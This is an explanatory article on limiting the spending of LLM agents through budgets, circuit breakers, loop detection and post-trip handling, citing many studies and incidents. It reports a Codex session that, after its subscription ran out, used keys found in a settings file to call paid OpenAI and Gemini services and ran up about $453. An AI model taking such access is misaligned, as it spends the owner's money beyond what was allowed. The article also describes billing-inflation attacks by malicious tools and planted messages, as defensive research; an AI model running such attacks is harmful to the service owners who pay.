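The recovery account holds tokens for retrying tasks. If a task uses up its grant, gets stuck in a loop or fails temporarily, the host freezes it and may let the agent try again with a fresh context built from verified facts. All tasks share the account, which held 10% of the cap in the experiments, where a run could make at most three recovery attempts. Neither success nor failure refills the account. If failures refilled it, an attacker could get more tokens by causing them.

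The guarantee holds only if the host is secure, the provider respects the output maximum and reports usage correctly, and the agent has no other way to call a model. The host also needs a reliable record to check each task against, so the approach suits refunds and flight changes better than open-ended research, where nobody can list the tasks in advance.

### What the limits saved and what they cost

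Chen and colleagues used 442 customer-service and similar tasks to set the budgets, then tested the system on 127 others. They compared it with an agent that had the same task graph but no grants or recovery pool. Without attacks, the budgets made little difference. The agent using Qwen3.8-Flash completed 76% of tasks either way and used 0.2% more tokens with budgets.

The researchers then planted long messages in the context, inflated a tool's output or faked timeout errors. At the highest intensity, the results for Qwen were:

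| Attack | Tokens per task, no budgets | Tokens per task, with budgets | Tasks completed, no budgets | Tasks completed, with budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to four planted messages of 128 KiB | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% | 43% |
| One tool output inflated by 512 KiB | 912,800 | about 211,000 | – | 3 points lower |
| Up to four false timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% | 48% |

With the huge tool output, the budgets cut token use by 77% and had little effect on success. With planted messages, they cut tokens per attempt by 23%, but the agents also completed a smaller share of tasks. Tokens per completed task therefore rose slightly, from about 482,000 without budgets to 495,000 with them.

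The saving on false timeouts was small partly because the test's four errors raised the unprotected agent's token use only from 179,400 to 218,300. A tool that returned errors forever would test a ceiling better. The experiments also used single agents with tools, so they don't show how the system would work for a team of agents.

Averaged over all attack intensities, the recovery pool raised the share of tasks the agent completed from 21% to 58% under planted messages, from 23% to 64% under inflated output, and from 31% to 55% under false timeouts. In each case, recovery used less than 40% of the tokens set aside for it. A host that stops every task at its limit would therefore have lost many tasks that needed only a modest second attempt.

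### Dividing a budget among agents

When an agent delegates, its budget has to cover the agents it starts. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) gives each agent a contract that sets its resources, deadline and criteria for success. The main rule is that the budgets of the agents below a parent can't total more than the parent's own.

One proposal is for a parent agent to divide the money among other agents equally, in proportion to the expected difficulty of each task, or according to what the agents request. The parent keeps 10% to 15% in reserve for coordination and surprises. With $10 and a 10% reserve, an equal split would give three agents $3 each. If one finishes after spending $1, the remaining $2 goes into a shared pool for the others.

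*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves by induction that the rule holds for any number of levels. An agent with no agents below it stays within its own budget. A parent's own spending plus the budgets it hands out can't exceed what it received, so if every branch below it stays within budget, its whole branch does too. The same reasoning applies at each level up to the top. The host can check the planned budgets before making any model call. This avoids the problem with nested turn limits, where three agents with modest limits could take 6,510 turns between them.

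Agents can together overspend their parent's budget even if each has a lower ceiling than the parent. A parent with $10 could give three agents ceilings of $9 each, allowing them to spend $27 in total. *Bounded Agents* (2026) requires ceilings to fall along a chain of delegation, but also has the infrastructure, rather than the agents, track usage. In *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, a new agent's limits are taken from what its parent has left.

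*Concordat* (2026), a toolkit for agent conversations, also subtracts a new agent's share from its parent's budget. But version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $10 that gave another agent −$5 would have ended up with $15. That version also did nothing when a dollar budget ran out. The next version fixed both faults, which tests using only ordinary amounts could easily have missed.

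Even a correctly divided budget is unusable if each agent's share is less than it must reserve for a call. Khan also split the cap of $0.00060 equally among the three agents. Each got $0.00020 but had to reserve $0.00031, so none could start. With a cap of $0.00100, each agent got enough and all three finished.

Ye and Tan tested their contracts on 50 research topics with three agents, a researcher, an analyst and a report writer. They report no violations of the rule for dividing budgets. But one agent used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000 before the host stopped it, because the host counted a call's tokens only after the call finished.

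In another experiment, Ye and Tan had two agents write and review code for 70 problems. Contracts reduced average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, while the success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The 50,000-token budget probably wasn't responsible for most of the reduction, since the average run used far less. Agents under contract were also limited to three rounds of revision instead of six, and their prompts told them how much they had left.

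Better planning can reduce the quality lost to a smaller budget. In *ZEBRA* (Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, 2026), a model estimates how much each stage of a job would benefit from extra money, and an algorithm uses those estimates to divide the budget. On 150 programming tasks, this method preserved 94.4% of the quality at half the usual spending, compared with 88.1% when the model divided the money directly.

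### When old tool output keeps costing money

A budget for new work can run out because the provider also bills each call for the old text in the history. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues examine how a malicious tool can exploit this. The tool returns a plausible result padded with filler and suggests a reason to call it again. The host keeps the result in the history, and the provider bills for it each time the agent continues.

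The researchers ran 243 sessions on six model families, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and others well behind the models of late 2026. The malicious tools used six strategies: they kept sending filler, changed its format, spread their requests over several tools, started small and grew, asked for long answers, or adjusted the amount of filler to avoid a suspected limit.

The largest amplification factor, which is a session's total input tokens divided by the input tokens in its first call, was 14,293. The sessions began with a request of 2 to 10 tokens, so the first call could be very small. If it contained 100 tokens, the session would total about 1.4 million input tokens, or $5.72 on Opus 5.5 without caching. Ordinary sessions reached factors of up to 209 because they also resend their history.

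The most expensive of the 78 sessions with a list price cost $3.40. Those sessions come from a slightly larger set of 256, so the session with the highest factor wasn't necessarily the most expensive. Of the 69 attacked sessions among the 78, 51 cost more than 10 cents, while the most expensive of the nine ordinary ones cost 2.5 cents. The attack is a real expense for a service with many users, but it seems much worse when measured by the factor than by price.

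Deleting old tool results would remove most of this cost, but the agent may need them. The researchers compared three ways of handling the history in 144 sessions with two providers. The host either kept everything, deleted earlier results, or replaced them with short lists of facts extracted by ordinary code. When the tools kept adding useless text, keeping everything cost 22% to 36% more than deleting earlier results and 21% to 30% more than replacing them with lists. The sessions were short, so the typical difference was about a hundredth of a cent.

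In the other half of the sessions, the tasks required earlier results. With deletion, the agent completed only 2 of 12 with each provider. With compression, it completed 10 of 12 with one provider and 11 of 12 with the other, about as many as with the full history. Compression looks like the best choice here, although the tasks had clear facts that code could pick out. Deciding what to keep from a long legal document would be harder.

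### Tying money to progress

Zhang and colleagues also tested limits that the host applies before sending old tool output back to the model. The limits cap the size of the prompt, its growth from one call to the next, the number of tool calls and total spending. Together they stopped all 41 recorded attacks under each of three settings, but the attacker couldn't react to the limits because the attacks were replayed from recordings.

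The limits also stopped legitimate work. The medium limit on tool calls interrupted all 60 ordinary workflows, which were 8 to 12 steps long, on the sixth turn. The researchers replaced it with a rule based on how fast the history grew, which interrupted none of them, although the spending cap still stopped seven.

The next experiment linked the spending cap to progress. An agent started with a cap of $0.10. The cap rose to $0.13 once the host had verified seven of a task's ten milestones, and to $0.16 after all ten, so that the agent could write its answer. The agent's own claims of progress didn't count. On 24 tasks with Mistral Small 4, the agent completed 22 under this policy. With a fixed cap of $0.10, it completed 13 and was cut off before finishing nine others.

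The comparison doesn't separate the effect of checking progress from the effect of having more money. A run with a fixed cap of $0.16 might have completed just as many tasks. The order of the runs also mattered. The fixed-cap run completed 4 of 12 tasks when it went first and 9 of 12 when it went second, after the other run had filled the provider's cache. The policy's advantage over a higher fixed cap would be that an agent making no progress could never get the extra six cents, but this test didn't measure that.

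Sessions could also exceed the fixed cap, because the host stopped further calls only after one had crossed the limit. The median session under this cap cost $0.104.

Few developers of agent tools seem to provide such limits. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,830 public code repositories for servers and connections that use the Model Context Protocol. Only 71 had any visible limit of these kinds, and none had all four. These counts probably understate how many agents have a budget, because the host that runs the agent is usually a better place for one than the tool's server.

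### Limits at the gateway and the provider

A company can route all its agents' calls through a gateway, which can refuse them before they reach a model. *5 Ways to Stop Azure AI Agents from Blowing Your Budget* (Bertram, 2026) describes such a gateway in Microsoft's Azure cloud, quoting Microsoft's reference guide. The gateway has one limit on tokens per minute and another for a longer period, such as a day. An agent that exceeds the per-minute limit gets an error and can try again shortly. If it exceeds the daily quota, it gets a different error until the next day, however often it retries.

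Bertram's sample agent may use up to 20,000 tokens per minute and 4 million per day. The per-minute limit alone would allow 28.8 million tokens a day, which would cost about $115 at Opus 5.5's input price. The daily limit stops the agent at 4 million tokens, or about $16, which it would reach in 3 hours and 20 minutes at full speed.

If the gateway is set to estimate the size of each prompt first, it can refuse one that would exceed the agent's limit. Otherwise, a prompt may go through even after the agent has passed its limit, because the gateway detects the overrun only from the model's response. The gateway doesn't add up usage across a whole installation, so an agent that runs in two regions has two budgets. In Bertram's example, the gateway identifies each agent by a name that the agent's software supplies, so a new name would start a new count. Bertram recommends using a verified identity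 instead.

A gateway can't limit calls that bypass it. *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026), a post by the developer dev112 on OpenAI's forum, describes such a case. In July 2026, dev112 divided a large image and video analysis job among ten sessions of OpenAI's Codex and told each to keep working until it had finished. One session used up the allowance in dev112's monthly subscription, then wrote scripts that called OpenAI's pay-per-use service with a key from a settings file in the same folder.

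The scripts made 1,917 requests in one day and used 62.2 million tokens, which cost about $453. They also used a key for Google's Gemini. Codex's log didn't show the calls because the scripts ran as separate programs. Dev112 had told the agent not to use the ChatGPT website but hadn't mentioned paid services.

Dev112's company had set a spending limit of $600, alerts at 80% and 100% of it, and a monthly cap of $600 on automatic refills. Its July bill was $812.47. Three refills during the incident added $329.25. Dev112 says the limit behaved like a notification, but doesn't claim that it malfunctioned. One customer's report can't show whether the limit acted late or was never meant to stop calls. An owner can find out by setting a limit of a few dollars on a test account and trying to exceed it.

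The subscription allowance stopped the agent from using the subscription, but the agent moved to an account that was still open. *Bounded Autonomy* assumes that agents have no other route to a model, so meeting that assumption is a serious practical requirement. Dev112 now recommends keeping keys out of folders where agents work. Another forum user suggested that Codex should ask before incurring charges and let the user approve a maximum amount. That would help with calls Codex makes itself, but not with scripts that already have a key.

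### Does every run need a hard ceiling?

The case for a hard ceiling on every run rests on four premises:

1. A run can continue after its work has stopped being useful, and nobody can reliably tell in advance which runs will.
2. Further calls cost money.
3. There is some amount that the owner isn't willing to lose on the run.
4. Models, alerts and people don't reliably stop a run before it reaches that amount.

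If all four are true, the owner needs a limit at or below that amount which stops the run automatically.

Good evidence shows that agents can keep running without doing anything useful. Besides the faults and incidents described earlier, Khan collected 63 confirmed reports of agents exceeding their expected cost, from public discussions of 21 open-source projects between 2023 and 2026. The largest loss was about $2,150. Because Khan looked for projects with such problems, the reports show that the problems recur in independent software, but they can't be used to estimate how common the problems are.

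People don't always stop runs in time, although somebody who watches an agent closely can. The accounting agent spent $50,000 in under an hour, and the operator of the DN42 agent noticed only after a day. Ye and Tan repeat a story about two agents that asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. They don't name the team involved, so the story deserves less weight than the other two. The bill would average about $3 a minute, which is easy to overlook on a busy account.

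A single ceiling for the whole account limits the total loss, but one stuck agent can still use up the others' money. A ceiling on each run prevents this, so it is most useful when several runs share an account. An account ceiling may be enough for a hobbyist with one agent.

Ceilings can end useful work. In the experiments, a fixed cap of $0.10 stopped nine of 24 tasks, and grants without a recovery pool left most attacked tasks unfinished. A ceiling also doesn't account for how close the agent is to finishing. Suppose a run has spent its full $10 and needs another $2 to attempt a result worth $50. Continuing is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 4%, whatever the agent has already spent.

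This is a good reason to save the work at the ceiling and let the owner extend it, but not to let the run continue automatically, because the same reasoning would justify the next $2 and the $2 after that. An agent stuck in a loop can always report that it is nearly done, so the owner, or a check like the verified milestones, has to judge whether the chance is still above 4%.

The other objection is that attackers can deliberately exhaust a ceiling, as in the earlier example of the online shop whose $500 daily cap ran out after 131 long conversations. A ceiling on each run makes this harder. If each conversation is limited to $0.50, over four times the normal $0.11, the attacker needs 1,000 conversations to use up the same cap.

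A persistent attacker could still shut the agent down by using up its budget. A hospital that fears an outage more than a large bill should therefore set a much higher spending ceiling and reserve part of the budget for known patients. It still needs a ceiling, because without one the bill could grow beyond what the hospital can pay, and the service would stop when the money ran out.

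## Circuit breakers and checks for progress

A spending limit stops a stuck agent only after the agent has used up its budget. A circuit breaker can stop it sooner by blocking further calls once failures or other warning signs pass a threshold. Michael Nygard popularized the idea among programmers with his 2007 book *Release It!*, a guide to building reliable systems.

### How a circuit breaker works

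The names come from electrical wiring, where current flows through a closed circuit and stops at an open one. Martin Fowler's *Circuit Breaker* (2014) builds a simple version in code. While the breaker is closed, calls go through and the breaker counts failures, resetting the count after each success. The fifth failure in a row opens the breaker, which then refuses every call without trying it. After a wait, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a trial call through. The breaker closes if the trial succeeds; otherwise, the wait starts again.

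Suppose the shop's billing agent and refund agent look up orders with the same tool, which stops responding for ten minutes. Each attempt takes 15 seconds, five for the model to request the lookup and ten for the lookup to time out. Without a breaker, each agent makes about 40 attempts before the tool recovers. If each agent's context starts at the same size and grows at the same rate as in the earlier example, the two agents' input costs $3.76 on Opus 5.5 without caching.

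Now suppose the agents share a breaker with a threshold of five failures and a waiting time of two minutes. The refund agent starts five seconds after the billing agent:

| Minutes into the outage | Breaker | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 to 0:45 | Closed | Five lookups fail |
| 0:45 | Opens | The host pauses both agents; a sixth lookup, already under way, fails at 0:50 |
| 2:50 | Half-open | A trial lookup fails after ten seconds |
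| 5:00, 7:10 and 9:20 | Half-open | Three more trials fail |
| 10:00 | Open | The tool recovers, but nobody is using it |
| 11:30 | Half-open, then closed | A trial succeeds and the agents continue |

The breaker cuts lookups from about 80 to 11. The agents make only six model calls before the pause, and the input costs about 6 cents, but they resume 90 seconds later than they could have.

This saving depends on the host pausing the agents. A refused lookup takes almost no time, so an agent that just receives an error can try again after five seconds instead of 15. Over ten minutes, each agent could make about 120 model calls, and the two together would cost about $30, eight times as much as with no breaker. Fowler points out that callers need a plan for handling refused calls. With agents, the host should carry out that plan. It can also make the trial lookups itself, since they only read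 data.

Counting failures in a row misses a tool that fails four times out of five, because each success resets the count. Fowler suggests tripping the breaker at a certain failure rate instead, such as 50%, and Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* counts recent failures within a set period. Errors that occur while the tool is working properly shouldn't count, such as a failed lookup after a customer types a nonexistent order number.

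A breaker on the accounting agent's formatting tool could have opened after five failures, long before the agent made 15,000 calls. But it would also have blocked formatting for every undamaged record. Counting failures separately for each record would have avoided this.

### Retries at several layers

Retrying is often the right response to an error. *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* (Ghadge, 2024) gives the example of a service that fails once in 100 calls. With one retry, both attempts fail only once in 100 × 100 = 10,000 calls. This assumes the failures are independent, as they might be with brief network faults, whereas a call that reads a corrupted record fails every time.

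Retries multiply when several layers each make their own. Suppose a lead agent starts a subagent up to three times, the subagent requests a tool up to three times per run, and the tool's software sends each request to a database up to three times. If the database is down, it receives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls. The subagents' histories show only nine failed tool requests, so a developer reading them would underestimate the load. Three attempts is the default in Amazon's toolkit for the Kotlin programming language, according to AWS's *Retries*. Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* gives an example in which retries at five layers multiply the load by 243.

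Amazon generally recommends retrying at only one layer. For agents, the best layer is usually the ordinary code below the model, because retrying there uses no tokens. The tool's error message should then show that the tool has already retried, because otherwise the model may reasonably call it again.

Increasing the delay between attempts also helps. If a program retries once a second, it makes 600 attempts in ten minutes. If it waits one second after the first failure and doubles the wait each time, it makes only ten, ignoring the time the calls take. Amazon adds a random amount, called jitter, to each delay so that programs that failed together don't all retry together, as ten subagents started by the same lead agent easily could.

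Delays slow a loop without ending it, so Amazon also limits the number of retries. In its toolkits, retries draw on a shared quota that successful requests refill, as AWS's *Retry behavior* explains. Amazon has reservations about circuit breakers because they switch a system abruptly between two modes, which makes the system harder to test and can delay recovery.

### Loops without errors

A breaker that counts errors has nothing to count if every call succeeds. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, a Codex user describes about 25,660 model and other API calls in a period of roughly 16 hours that produced no finished images. The logs showed no error from the image generator and none about quotas or rate limits. The sessions kept checking on images that they never started to generate. The user suspects that Codex itself was stuck restarting and compacting its history, since some sessions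 compacted 13 or 14 times in one minute. This is one customer's analysis, but it shows why a host needs other signs that work has stopped:

| Trigger | A false alarm | A loop it misses | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical calls with identical arguments | An agent checks whether a long job has finished | An agent rewords the same search each time | Almost nothing |
| Repeated handoffs between the same pair | A writer and a reviewer improve a draft over several rounds | Three agents pass a customer around in a circle | Almost nothing |
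| Unchanged task state | An agent reads 30 files before making its first edit | An agent makes an edit, undoes it and makes it again | A developer has to define progress for each type of task |
| Unusual spending rate | The owner starts a large job on purpose | A cheap model makes one useless call every ten minutes | Metering, and records of normal runs |
| Another model's judgment | The reviewing model mistakes a slow search for a stuck one | The agent writes convincing reports of progress | Extra model calls |

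Comparing calls works better if the host compares their results too. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, define a loop as a repeated call that returns the same result as before. In their tests with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 29.9% of repeated calls returned something new. A detector that ignored results would have raised a false alarm on those. A basic version of the better check takes only a few lines:

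```python
recent = deque(maxlen=20)

step = (tool, arguments, result)
recent.append(step)
if recent.count(step) >= 4:
    pause_agent("same call, same result")
```

The threshold of four matches the one in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector* also lists a threshold of three for an action that keeps causing errors and six for two actions that alternate. The window of 20 comes from *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), which describes a similar check, added because limits on iterations were too coarse. A short window can miss long loops. If an agent cycles through ten different calls, each appears only twice in the last 20, so a threshold of three or four would not catch the loop.

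An agent that repeats itself is more likely to fail, but it may still succeed. In Chen and Singh's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the runs that contained a loop and 12% of those that didn't. A host that stopped the agent at its first repeated result would therefore have ended slightly more successful runs than failed ones.

Amazon's Strands Agents can require a minimum number of different agents among the most recent handoffs. *Swarm Multi-Agent Pattern* gives an example that requires at least three among the last eight. This catches billing and refunds agents that keep handing a customer back and forth, but it misses a loop of three agents. The version 1 documentation lists the check as off by default.

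Similar wording is another possible sign of a loop. In *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, George, Ray and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 1,575 runs of a stock-market application, 57 of which contained a useless cycle. Some of these 57 runs ended in an error at the step limit, while in others the agent silently fetched information it already had.

| Detector | Share of the 57 found | Share of alarms that were right |
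|---|---|---|
| Repeated sequences of steps | 88% | 30% |
| Similar outputs | 91% | 16% |
| Both together | 86% | 62% |

The detector for similar outputs raised 267 false alarms, mainly because it treated different companies' share prices as nearly the same text. The combined method raised about 30. These are the best results from several settings tried on the same runs, so results in a new application would probably be worse. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) rebuilt the detectors and tested them on other runs. The combined method scored a failed run higher than a successful one 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But this tested whether the detectors could recognize failure in general, and many failed runs contain no loop.

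A host can stop a writer agent and a critic agent once their revisions barely change the draft's meaning. In an example from *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026), their answer to a yes-or-no question grew from 16 words to 162 over four rounds. The host then skipped the last two of six planned rounds because the two most recent revisions had hardly changed the answer's meaning. The full method also used a model to score each draft, and counting those calls, it was the most expensive policy tested.

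Checks on the task's actual state are harder to fool than checks on the text. *Bounded Autonomy*, by Chen and colleagues, describes a host that looks for identical calls, repeated errors and a lack of verified changes, without asking a model. For tasks without a record to check, such as open-ended research, *AgentLoop* (2026) has the host assess whether another round is likely to add information, and whether the agent lacks evidence or hasn't used what it has.

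Monitoring the spending rate would have exposed the accounting agent quickly. Bertram's monitoring example totals each agent's tokens over 15-minute intervals. If the accounting agent's charges had been totaled the same way, they would have reached about $12,500 in the first interval. The Codex user's case is harder because earlier jobs had made more calls and finished normally, so a limit low enough to stop the useless work would have stopped those jobs too. Calls per finished image would have been a better measure than total calls.

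Using another model to judge a run can be expensive because the second model has to read the run's history. In the earlier run of 250 calls, checking the full history after every tenth call would add about 1.66 million input tokens, or $6.65 on Opus 5.5 without caching. That is about a tenth of the run's own input cost. Planted text that misleads the agent can also mislead the reviewing model.

Some detectors predict failure instead of looking for loops. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) trained one on coding runs and set it to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. It saved 14.6% to 20.4% of all tokens, depending on the agent's model. On the model with the 20.4% saving, a rule based only on how long the run had lasted saved 11.4%. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reads signals inside the model while it works. In a text-based crafting game, it cut generated tokens by 60% with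 a target of keeping 90% of successful runs, and by 45% with a target of 95%. Customers of closed models can't use this method because they have no access to those signals.

### Will capable models stop by themselves?

Hosts wouldn't need any of these detectors if models could reliably recognize that they were stuck. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this, using GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7 and three others. They recorded runs in four settings, including software repair and warehouse management, then replayed each run and asked the model after every turn how much more budget it needed, or whether success was now impossible.

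Stopping a run when the model first said "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. That is a useful result for a check that needs no special training. However, GPT-5.2 said "impossible" in only 124 of its 215 failed runs, and Opus in 62 of 169. On failed runs, the models still expected success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. A researcher also asked the models after every turn whether they expected to succeed, but ordinary agents aren't asked this.

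Other evidence suggests that models can stop once they are alerted to the problem. *RADAgent* (2026) describes an agent for analyzing DNA data whose open model sometimes repeats a tool call after finishing its task. When the host detected the repetition and told the model to write its summary, the loop ended in 12 of 14 cases. The other two continued until they reached the limit on calls. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* that ended their own relay did so without a reminder, but took an hour.

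Training can also reduce loops. Chen and Singh's team trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the action that had eventually broken a loop over the one that had continued it. The share of tasks with a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, and the model succeeded about as often in a third as many steps. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, also completed more tasks after the same training.

But a model can't recognize that it is repeating a call if its history has no record of the earlier one. The same team removed the record of the latest tool call from copies of 300 histories. Qwen3-8B repeated that call 48.8% of the time without the record and 3.3% of the time with it. Compaction can remove such records from any model's history. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped least of the three Gemini models when it had its full history, but its loop rate nearly tripled when the host summarized that history. In a loop between different companies'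 agents, each agent may see only reasonable questions from its partner. If the Codex user is right, the fault in that case was in the software around the model, so a more capable model would make little difference.

Outside limits would be unnecessary only if models stopped nearly every time, including after compaction, in loops spread over several agents, and when an attacker is trying to keep them going. Ordinary tests can't easily show this. If a model stops in all of n test loops, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 loops without a failure. The largest set of failed runs for any model in *BAGEN* was 306, so even if a model had stopped in all of them, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. Attackers would also search for the cases that the tests missed. Better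 models can make limits interrupt work less often, but keeping a counter in the host uses almost no resources.

### What should happen after a trip

The host should stop the smallest part of the system that contains the whole loop. If one subagent keeps calling a broken tool, the host can stop it and tell its parent why. If the billing and refund agents keep questioning each other, stopping only the refund agent may lead the billing agent to start a new one, so the host needs to stop both. If the host can't tell where the loop is, it should stop the whole tree of agents, along with any background programs and scheduled jobs they started.

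Blocking a repeated call without stopping the agent saves little. Chen and Singh's team returned the earlier result whenever Qwen3-8B repeated a call. The model still attempted repeat calls in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the block, and used about as many tokens. *Doom Loop Detection*, a guide from OpenRouter, which sells access to many models, says that a model can retry a blocked call until some other limit ends the run. OpenRouter's toolkit lets developers set stronger responses as the repetition continues, such as handing the next turn to a more capable model, which may break the loop. Developers can also exempt tools that repeat harmlessly, such as one that checks a job's status.

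The host should save the messages, files and other results so far. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a stopped agent report what it finished, why it couldn't continue and what would help, such as a password. It may be better for the host to write the reason, because a stuck agent may not have detected that it was stuck.

Actions outside the conversation need more care. Suppose the breaker trips while the refund agent is waiting for confirmation of a $40 refund. In *Bounded Autonomy*, the host first checks the shop's records. If the refund went through, the host keeps it and doesn't repeat it. If it didn't, the agent may try again under its original permissions. If the host can't find out, it doesn't allow another attempt. Amazon advises developers to make such requests safe to repeat, for example by attaching an identifier that lets the payment service recognize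 a duplicate.

Undoing actions automatically is riskier than recording them. The host can delete a temporary file, but it can't unsend an email, and reversing a correct refund would create a new mistake. The record should also list anything that keeps costing money after the agent stops. For example, the DN42 agent's five cloud machines would have kept running up charges after the agent stopped.

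The record should then go to a person who can act on it, and should include the repeated step, the cost so far and any unresolved actions. Fowler recommends letting operations staff open and close breakers by hand. If nobody answers, the agents should stay stopped unless an outage would do more harm than the expected cost of letting them run.

Resuming automatically after a wait makes sense when a tool is down, because the tool may recover. But waiting doesn't change the instructions or history that led two agents to repeat themselves, so they are likely to do it again. After repeated identical errors, *Bounded Autonomy* requires new evidence, or independent confirmation that a retry is safe, before the run resumes. The new attempt must also fit within the run's limited recovery pool. A fresh start can help if the first attempt merely went wrong. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, restarting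 runs that seemed likely to fail raised the share of solved tasks by 3 to 4 percentage points but used 20.5% to 36.9% more tokens.

The Codex user's sessions show how easily a restart can bypass a stop. The user logged out and back in when the application asked, and the same sessions resumed. One session started 76 times in 29 hours. If each start had come with a new limit of 250 turns, that session could have taken 19,000 turns without exceeding the limit on any single start. The host therefore has to record outside the session that the breaker has tripped, and check that record before every start, whether the request comes from a user logging in, a scheduled job or a parent agent trying again.
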